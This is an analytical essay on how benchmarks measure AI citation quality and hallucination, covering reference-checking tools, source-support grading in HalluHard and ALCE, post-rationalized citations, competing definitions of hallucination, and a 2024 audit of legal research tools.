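The real references in a test can also be too easy. The test in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has two parts. The first has 3,586 references from bibliographic databases and 2,500 fakes that the researchers generated by editing such records. They replaced a technical term in the title, paraphrased the title or made up a new one on the same topic. They also added, removed or invented authors and changed venues, years and DOIs. The second part has 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from actual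 manuscripts. A reference counts as fake if any important field is wrong, so the label covers careless mistakes as well as inventions.

These percentages follow from the counts in the paper:

| Checker | Sensitivity, generated | Sensitivity, manuscripts | Specificity, generated | Specificity, manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67% | 20% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
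| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 6% | 74% |
| GPTZero (a commercial tool) | 72% | 72% | 83% | 53% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 accepted every real reference in the generated part but rejected nearly half of those from manuscripts. The database records are clean and complete, whereas authors abbreviate, leave out details and cite preprints that have since appeared elsewhere. A user who relied on the score from the generated part would expect the model never to reject a real reference.

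Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite and rejected almost all of the clean records, for reasons that aren't clear. Shi and colleagues found that the web versions of chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, so the scores for general models may mix answers from memory with answers from a search.

Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both parts. But Mixtral, GPT-5.2 and Claude all caught a much larger share of the generated ones. It is also puzzling that for four of the eight checkers, including Mixtral and Gemini, the specificity in the two parts agrees to within 0.04 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically produce differences of about one point. Another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

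### Invented works and obscure real ones

A test may also overstate a model's ability if it leaves out obscure works. Fan and colleagues examined this in *HalluHard* with 350 short questions, separate from the main test. For research papers and artworks, they compared two groups of 50 questions each. One group covered works that do not exist, such as a paper called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". The other covered real but little-known works, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and art from local galleries. Both groups used the same question templates, such as asking for a paper's authors or DOI.

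Models abstained more often on the invented works and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure paper leaves a few. Those few traces give a guess some chance of being right, and training rewards models for guessing. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure works, but the DeepSeek models abstained less often.

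A test that uses only invented works would therefore make these models look more cautious than they are. It would also give full marks to a model that treats every unfamiliar title as fake, although that model would reject a real paper with six citations. To catch this, a test needs obscure real works alongside the invented ones. It should also distinguish "I cannot verify this paper" from "this paper does not exist", because the first is an honest reply in both cases and the second is wrong for the obscure paper.

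The result may not carry over fully to references that models invent. Those often contain parts of real records, so they may be more familiar to a model than a title made up for a test. Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained far more often on these short questions than in long answers. So a model may decline to say who wrote a nonexistent paper when asked directly, yet cite a similar invented one in an essay.

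### Five checking tools

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five tools that anyone can use to check a reference list. They took 104 references from three scholarly documents and found by hand that 33 had problems. These ranged from untraceable works to wrong authors and broken DOIs. The percentages here again come from the published counts:

| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
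|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 52% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 61% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 25% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 72% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it also flagged half of the good references. HalRef's precision was no better than chance, since flagging all 104 references would have given 32%. HalRef is designed for papers in the layout of one computational linguistics organisation, which may partly explain its result. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to software that misreads PDF files and to gaps in the databases. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems come from a single document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. But false alarms are too common in every tool to be an accident of the sample.

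### When fakes are rare

About a third of the references in that comparison had problems. In most published work the share is far lower, and precision depends heavily on it. If p is the share of fakes among the references, then

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a checker with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, close to the best result on manuscripts in *CiteAudit*. The lowest rate comes from the PubMed Central audit, which found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, according to Badalova and Mayr. The calculations are original to this table.

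| Share of fakes | Fakes flagged per million references | Real references flagged per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 4,046 in 97.1 million | about 40 | about 50,000 | 0.08% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. At the lowest rate, it would flag about 4.9 million of the 97.1 million references, and about 3,800 of the flagged references would be fakes. For half of its flags to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.996%, or one false alarm in 25,000 real references.

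Gemini 3 Pro's results in *CiteAudit* show the same effect on a smaller scale. Its sensitivity and specificity were the same on the generated and manuscript sets, but its precision fell from 79% to 46% because fake references made up 41% of the first set and only 14% of the second. Precision on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in a journal.

False alarms matter most where a flag has consequences. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers, and that its organisers issued a statement on rejecting papers for this. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of real references, a paper with 40 real references will get two false flags on average. If the errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one. An editor can use a tool like this to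 choose which references to look up, but its flags can't justify a rejection without a manual check.

Running several checkers helps less when they search the same databases. If their errors were independent, each flag from a 95% checker would multiply the odds that a reference is fake by 19. At the PubMed Central rate, a reference flagged by four such checkers would then have an 84% chance of being fake. But four of the five tools in Badalova and Mayr's comparison search Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, so all four could easily flag a real report that is missing from those databases.

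## Whether the source says what it is cited for

A source supports a claim if someone who read only that source would have good grounds to accept the claim. A valid source may not support the claim it is cited for, because a correct reference can lead to a paper that never makes the claim, or that contradicts it.

Fan and colleagues give an example from HalluHard. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions published in 2024, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the model got its details right. But the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so it contradicts the claim.

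### Partial support

Many failures are harder to classify. Suppose the 2025 guideline in the fictitious tolumerin example contains this sentence: "Adults with moderately reduced kidney function should take no more than 20 mg a day; the limit for other adults is 60 mg." A model could cite it for any of these claims:

| Claim | Relation to the guideline |
|---|---|
| Adults should take no more than 20 mg a day. | drops the qualifier about kidney function |
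| Adults with moderately reduced kidney function can take more than other adults. | reverses the direction |
| Adults with any kidney disease should take no more than 20 mg a day. | is broader than the guideline |
| Adults with moderately reduced kidney function should take no more than 20 mg a day, split into two doses. | adds a detail |
| A daily dose of 30 mg is too high for adults with moderately reduced kidney function. | follows from the guideline, which does not mention 30 mg |

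All five claims are on the guideline's topic and share most of its words, so a reader could not tell them apart with a quick look at the page. The errors still matter, because a doctor who believed the first claim would limit most patients to a third of the dose they could take.

Papers differ on how fully a source must support the claim it is cited for. HalluHard fails a claim unless the source supports every part of it, and instructs its judge not to infer anything. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also accepts reasonable inference. In one of its examples, "highly effective" is a fair description of a vaccine because the source gives an efficacy above 90%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes a check that requires the cited extract to support only some of the statement's key points.

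The claim about 30 mg might fail under HalluHard's rule but would pass if the judge is allowed to make inferences. The claim with the added detail should fail under both rules, but it would pass a check for some key points. The same citations can therefore get very different scores even if every grader applies the rules correctly.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures of support as part of the ALCE benchmark. The benchmark gives a model a question and passages of about 100 words each, and the model has to cite passages for the statements in its answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

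ALCE automates the grading with a natural language inference model, a program trained to judge whether one text implies another. Let φ(p, s) be 1 if passage p implies statement s, and 0 if it does not. If a statement s cites a set of passages C, the program joins them into one text to calculate φ(C, s). Then:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, otherwise 0

A cited passage c is irrelevant if it does not support the statement s on its own (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other cited passages support s without c (φ(C without c, s) = 1).

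precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, otherwise 0

The scores for a whole answer are the averages of recall over its statements and of precision over its citations. Here is a made-up answer about tolumerin:

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The normal maximum is 60 mg a day. | 2025 guideline; 2024 trial | 1 | 1; 0 |
| The limit for moderately reduced kidney function fell from 40 mg to 20 mg. | 2019 guideline; 2025 guideline | 1 | 1; 1 |
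| The drug is safe for these patients over many years. | 2024 trial | 0 | 0 |
| Most doctors start with 10 mg. | none | 0 | – |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The trial in the first row scores 0 because the guideline gives the maximum and the trial does not. In the second row, neither guideline shows the change alone, but together they do, so both score 1.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the precision rule overlooks partial support. If one passage covers half of a sentence and another covers all of it, the program marks the first as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. Recall has a similar limitation, because a sentence with one unsupported detail scores the same as a sentence with no support. Later studies use the same names for different tests. *DEEPRUBRIC* calls its check for some key points "citation precision", so its scores are not comparable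 with ALCE's.

ALCE's results are from 2023, but they show that the correctness of an answer is a poor guide to the quality of its citations. When ChatGPT answered one set of ambiguous questions from five Wikipedia passages, its answers contained 40.4% of the expected facts, and citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, its answers still contained 38.3% of the expected facts, but citation recall was only 26.7%. Gao and colleagues note that a system could also get an almost perfect citation score while leaving out much of the answer, by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result.

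### How HalluHard grades a claim

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model reads the tested model's answers and asks natural follow-up questions until the conversation has three answers. The prompt tells the tested model to cite sources in the text. Fan and colleagues based the research questions on abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.

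To limit costs, they used 100 conversations for each subject other than programming and sampled five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. The grading has four steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with its reference. It skips references that have no claim attached.
2. A model searches the web for evidence on the claim. It runs up to five searches with five results each and stops early if it has enough.
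3. Software downloads the full text of the most promising pages and PDF files, then selects up to about 1,500 words that are most relevant to the claim.
4. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) gives one verdict on the reference and another on the content. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

Both verdicts are strict. The judge rejected one reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if either verdict is negative, so their hallucination rates include cases where a model misdescribed a real paper. They check programming answers for nonexistent packages and functions instead, so those results do not measure whether a source supports the claim.

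The third step matters because the short extracts in search results can omit the passage that supports a claim. SAFE, an earlier grading method, relied on these extracts and rejected a claim that certain hypothetical particles contribute to a rare decay. The extracts showed only that the cited paper was a general review of these particles. HalluHard's judge had the full text and found the supporting passage.

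### Why content is harder to judge

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Fan and colleagues then compared the automatic judges with the students' consensus:

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
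| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on content, but it beat the OpenAI model by only about four claims. In a separate check, a human reviewed 100 of its verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. These figures may be slightly high, because the reviewer was assessing verdicts the judge had already given.

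Checking a reference means comparing a few details with a record. To check content, a grader must find the right passage, understand it and decide how far the claim may depart from its wording. The students disagreed mainly about wording. One wanted the source to contain the claim's specific terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words.

The judge had the same difficulty and made errors in both directions. One model cited Dweck's 2006 book on mindsets for the advice that teachers should help struggling physics students with questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge rejected the claim because it found the general idea in the book but not these questions. The students who reviewed the claim accepted it. In a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri", the judge accepted a model's general rule about puns, but the human reviewer rejected it because the court had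 never stated so broad a rule. Such errors partly cancel out in an average, but they make the verdict on any single claim less reliable.

### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released in November and December 2025, with and without web search. The table gives the results for research questions. The last column is calculated from the others and does not appear in the paper.

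| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Either failed | Content failed where the reference was sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | about 24% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | about 66% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | about 49% |

The "content failed" column counts bad references as well as unsupported claims, because HalluHard instructs the judge to fail the content whenever the reference fails. That is why this column is almost the same as the total. A model that invented fewer references would improve its content score even if it described real papers as badly as before.

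To isolate support, the calculation has to leave out claims whose reference failed. Let r be the share of claims with a failed reference, h the share that failed either check, and c the share of content failures among claims with a sound reference. Every failure is either a bad reference or a good reference with unsupported content, so

h = r + (1 − r)c, and therefore c = (h − r) / (1 − r)

For Claude without search, this gives (84.0 − 38.6) / (100 − 38.6) = 45.4 / 61.4, or about 74%. With search it gives 22.6 / 93.0, or about 24%.

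The formula also shows how much of the improvement came from better references. If search had reduced Claude's reference failures to 7.0% and left c at 74%, the total would have fallen only from 84% to about 76%. It fell to 29.6%, so most of the improvement came from sources supporting the claims more often. For GPT-5.2, better references alone would have reduced the total from 75% to about 68%, but it fell to 52.6%. Even with search, about half of GPT-5.2's claims with a sound reference went beyond what the source supports, at least by HalluHard's strict standard.

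The comparison between the two models is less clear because they cited different kinds of sources. Fan and colleagues observe that Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so Claude's lower rate may partly reflect easier sources. A fairer comparison would give both models the same documents.

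Results also varied by subject. On medical guidelines, search reduced the total failure rate from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2. On legal cases, Claude's rate fell only from 44.8% to 33.0%, and GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

The share of citations whose source exists and supports the claim is 1 − h, or about 70% for Claude with search and 47% for GPT-5.2. This combined figure matters when a study measures support only for links that open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes one such benchmark, in which the share of citations supported by the cited page ranged from 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search). According to the paper, such scores overstate reliability if 3–13% of the addresses are invented. In the worst case, a system with 94% support and 13% invented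 addresses would have about 82% good citations (0.94 × 0.87).

### Newer models and longer searches

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents with web search, including several newer than those in HalluHard. Their software extracts each citation and the text it covers, then downloads the cited page. An LLM judge decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim and whether it supports the facts. These are some of the results:

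| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicked on these links and glanced at the pages would find little wrong, but about half of the claims from most of these models lack support. The newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet improved from 51.8% in version 4.5 to 58.7% in version 4.6. The failure rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are 23% and 41%, fairly close to the 24% and 49% calculated from HalluHard. This agreement is some reassurance, since the two tests used different questions and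 judges.

The exact figures warrant caution. The paper describes 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives those percentages, so each model probably answered only 30 questions. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it. Their software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that adds background from memory and then cites a source for its last sentence would lose marks for the background.

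Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic at least 92% of the time. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, and a model with more pages to read would plausibly be more likely to confuse which page a claim came from.

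But a longer search probably also changes the report. An agent that has used two tool calls may make a few simple claims, while one that has used 150 may make many detailed ones, which are harder to support. GPT-5.4's results also fall less steadily than overload might suggest. They drop by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, change much less between 10 and 100, and drop another 20 points at 150. A test would have to compare claims of similar difficulty to separate the effect of overload from that of harder claims.

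An unsupported citation does not always mean that the model made up the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) took claims that the cited pages did not support and checked them against the other pages the search had returned. Some of the claims had support there, so citing a different page would fix them. Research agents can also lose track of a source before they write the report, because many systems divide the work among agents that pass text to each other. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes checking a sample of sentences from each agent separately, so that developers can see where the mistakes enter.

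### Whether the model used the source

A citation can pass all these checks even if the model never relied on the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- the document is among those the model retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

The third condition, causal reliance, fails when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

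If a reader only wants evidence for a claim, it is enough that the cited source supports it. Whether the model relied on the source matters more for predicting what the model will do next. A model that remembers 40 mg as the limit for tolumerin may keep giving that figure after the guideline changes, and cite whichever document mentions it. Wallat and colleagues also argue that reliance matters in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and support is hard to check. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes two ways in which a model's legal reasoning and its citations can fail to match. The model can accurately cite a real authority that its verdict does not depend on, or it can reach a verdict that follows the real law but invent a citation for it.

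Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model had actually used the documents it cited. If it had, adding irrelevant text to another document should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. They gave Command R+, an open model from Cohere, real user questions with five retrieved documents each. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again.

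The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but not previously cited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when the document was random. These percentages cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time.

The figure of 57% therefore comes from one model, altered documents and the condition with the highest rate, so it does not mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues' abstract gives the figure less carefully, as "up to 57% of the citations". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and applies it generally to current systems that cite retrieved documents. This is a real case of a claim broader than the finding. A grader would probably accept the claim after reading only the abstract but reject it after reading the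 experiment.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still there.

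They also ran the test without the added words to measure how often the model would cite the document anyway. For relevant but uncited documents, this rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input. The model followed the added words in 14.0% of claims on the question set Wallat and colleagues used, and in 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% on three others. These rates are far below 57%, but the studies differ in the model, the choice of words and the cases they count, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

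Neither experiment shows where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered document contains the claim's words, so a model told to answer from the documents may just be following instructions. The model could also have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then chosen the citation by matching words, in which case the citation would be wrong but the answer would still have come from a document. However, a model that answers from memory may cite the original document both times because it is the best match. The rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often models answer from memory.

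Removing the document is a more direct test. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for a document d and a claim c:

score(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

If a model gives the limit of 20 mg in 90% of runs with the guideline and 10% without it, the guideline scores 0.8. A page about Germany would score close to 0 for the claim that Berlin is the capital, because the model gives that answer without the page too. But if two documents contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, so both score close to 0 even if the model relied on one of them.

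Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. In the main test, the agents followed the added words about as often as the original model, with differences between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. Only one difference was statistically significant, and that agent did worse than the original model. The reward depended on the answer and, for one agent, on steps in the search, so citing the wrong passage did not lower it. But the agents received fixed passages and could not search for themselves, so they might cite differently in normal use.

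## Whether the conclusion is true, and what counts as a hallucination

An answer can use its source faithfully and still be wrong, as with the answer of 40 mg taken from the 2019 guideline in the dose example. Conclusion accuracy (question T in the scheme) depends only on whether the final answer is true on the date the question was asked.

A grader can check the answer to a short factual question against a key, but a long answer may mix true and false statements, so the grader needs a rule for scoring it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, OpenAI and Georgia Tech) counts a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, although it notes that considering degrees of error would be natural. The grader also has to know what the user meant. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes cellphones,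 so every sentence of the reply could be true without answering the question.

Researchers and companies often publish the share of false answers as a "hallucination rate". Others use the term for something else, so a model can do well by one definition and badly by another.

### Three definitions

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) quotes an influential 2023 definition that describes hallucinated text as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition suits translation and summarisation, where the program works from a source text. A chatbot often has no such text, so some researchers compared its answers with facts about the world instead, and others with what the model had learned.

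*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this split. Huang and colleagues proposed two categories, one for errors about the world and one for departures from the supplied text. Augenstein and colleagues argued that factuality and hallucination are separate concepts. A grader needs an outside authority to judge whether a statement is factual, but can identify a hallucination by comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

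Three definitions are now in use:

- **Falsehood:** a hallucination is any false statement that sounds plausible. Kalai and colleagues use this definition.
- **No basis:** a hallucination is a statement without a basis in the training data or the supplied documents. Bang and colleagues use this one, and so do Fan and colleagues in HalluHard. It is also what the word means here.
- **Combined:** a hallucination is an answer that is either false or wrongly sourced. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, adopted this for a test of legal research tools.

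Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two with the Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. By the end of 2024 this was false, but it agreed with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. In their second example, a user provides a document in which the 2024 Games took place in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which Bang and colleagues call a hallucination that may be factual. But "Paris" is the wrong answer to a question about the document, so a lucky guess would be a clearer example of a true statement without a basis.

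### Four answers about a dose

Suppose the model in the tolumerin example learned nothing about the drug in training and has only the documents from its search. The right answer is 20 mg. The table shows which answers are hallucinations under each definition.

| Answer | Falsehood | No basis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported: 20 mg, citing the 2025 guideline | no | no | no |
| True but unsupported: 20 mg, a guess, citing the 2024 trial | no | yes | yes |
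| False but supported: 40 mg, citing the 2019 guideline | yes | no | yes |
| False and unsupported: 30 mg, a guess, citing the 2024 trial | yes | yes | yes |

If a test produced 100 answers, 25 of each kind, the hallucination rate would be 50% under the falsehood definition, 50% under the no-basis definition and 75% under the combined one. Only 25 answers would count as hallucinations under both of the first two definitions.

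Whether the answer counts as a hallucination also depends on what the model learned in training. If it had learned the 20 mg limit there and then cited the trial for it, the answer would have a basis, so it would no longer be a hallucination under the no-basis definition. It would still be one under the combined definition, because the trial does not support the limit.

HalluHard's scoring has the same effect, although its definition does not. Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of basis, but a wrong reference is enough to fail a claim, even a true one that the model correctly reproduced from its training data. They score this way because they cannot see the training data, so they ask models for sources and treat a source that nobody can locate as a clear case of a hallucinated reference. That is fair for the reference, which is itself a statement without a basis, but the claim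 attached to it may still have a basis.

### The case for separating hallucination from falsehood

The argument for the no-basis definition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure should track one ability, so that a better score shows that this ability has improved.
2. A model can state a falsehood because its data is stale, because its search returned the wrong documents or because it reasoned badly, as well as because it made something up.
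3. Falsehood alone therefore does not identify hallucination.

Fan and colleagues give "1+1=3" as an example of a reasoning error that they would not call a hallucination. Bang and colleagues add that the remedies differ. Giving a model documents adds knowledge, whereas teaching it to decline when it is unsure only prevents unsupported statements.

The conclusion follows, but the no-basis definition does not fully satisfy the first premise either. A model's statement may lack a basis because the training data never contained the fact, the model failed to learn it, or the model misread a document. Fan and colleagues point out that keeping to a supplied document also depends heavily on following instructions, as in the Cape Town example. The argument gives a good reason to separate stale data and bad reasoning from invention, but invention still has a mixture of causes.

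One objection is that outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues address this by writing questions from Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models were trained on. But as Fan and colleagues note, a model may have learned something different from another source, so an answer that contradicts Wikipedia does not necessarily contradict the training data. Bang and colleagues also ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. If a model describes the store's unusual collection of novels, evaluators can tell that the description has no basis without seeing the training data, but this method works only for invented subjects.

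Even if evaluators had full access to the training data, the definition would give odd results. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A model trained on much of the web has presumably seen most popular myths, so it could repeat them without hallucinating. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical version by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

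The two definitions would be closer if training data contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that a false statement cannot have a basis in entirely true data, so every false statement would be a hallucination under the no-basis definition. Real training data does contain errors, so a false statement can have a basis in it. A statement with no basis in the data can also happen to be true.

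Another objection is that falsehoods harm users whatever their origin. A patient who takes 40 mg instead of 20 mg faces the same danger whether the model invented the dose or found it in an old guideline. Supporters of the no-basis definition can accept this, since Bang and colleagues also want separate tests of factuality. The objection is still strong against anyone who publishes a hallucination rate without conclusion accuracy. A developer can use the hallucination rate to decide what to fix, but someone deciding whether to trust the product mainly needs to know how accurate its conclusions are.

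### Legal research tools in 2024

The ambiguity has already made some marketing claims unclear. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues argue that this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. They asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real case that another judge had decided. At Thomson Reuters, a competitor, one executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another used it for plausible responses that are completely false.

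Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false premise. The team entered all the questions into three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

The graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the sources of the correct ones. For example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct. It is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Without a citation, it is "ungrounded". Incorrect and misgrounded answers count as hallucinated, and refusals and ungrounded answers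 count as incomplete.

Another grader independently labelled 48 of the responses and agreed with the original label on 41 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77. Kappa is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so c was about 37%.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
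|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Westlaw and Practical Law are both Thomson Reuters products. The last column is calculated from the others. Magesh and colleagues also chart a rate of this kind for answers in which a tool responded directly. Practical Law seems as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the "hallucinated" column, but only because most of its answers were incomplete. Its complete answers were nearly as likely to be hallucinated as accurate.

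Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If mistakes occurred independently at a constant rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. By this rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap between them.

The three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 answering from memory, but the comparison may be unfair to GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer, and gave the legal tools no such instruction.

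These rates describe products from 2024, and LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool by the time the paper appeared, but the way the researchers combined errors still matters for later tests. One Lexis+ AI answer gave "undue burden" as the standard for abortion cases and cited a real decision that describes this standard, although the Supreme Court had since overruled the standard. A Westlaw answer attributed a rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.*, when the court had held the opposite. Both answers are hallucinations under the combined definition, but the first largely repeats its source and the second contradicts its source. Because the graders checked sources only for correct answers, the results do not show how many false answers were of each kind.

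### Separate scores for correctness and evidence

Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, score correctness and the use of evidence separately. They tested Orbit AI, a system that answers questions about a company's work from its documents, task list and chat messages. The test had 100 questions about a made-up workplace with 3 documents, 16 tasks and 16 messages. For 20 of the questions, the right response is that the information is not there.

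Software graded correctness by looking for expected words and values, and gave half marks for some partial answers. It graded faithfulness by checking whether the facts in the answer agreed with the evidence the model was given.

| Model and sources | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, documents only | 53.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, all three sources | 74.5% | 90.0% |
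| Llama 3.2, documents only | 45.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2, all three sources | 47.0% | 75.0% |

When Gemini had only the documents, it mostly kept to the evidence in them but often lacked the information it needed. For example, one question asked for two dates, but the documents contained only one. Gemini got half marks on that question with the documents alone and full marks once it could also read the task list. Counting every incorrect answer as a hallucination would have hidden the main problem, which was that Gemini didn't have access to the information.

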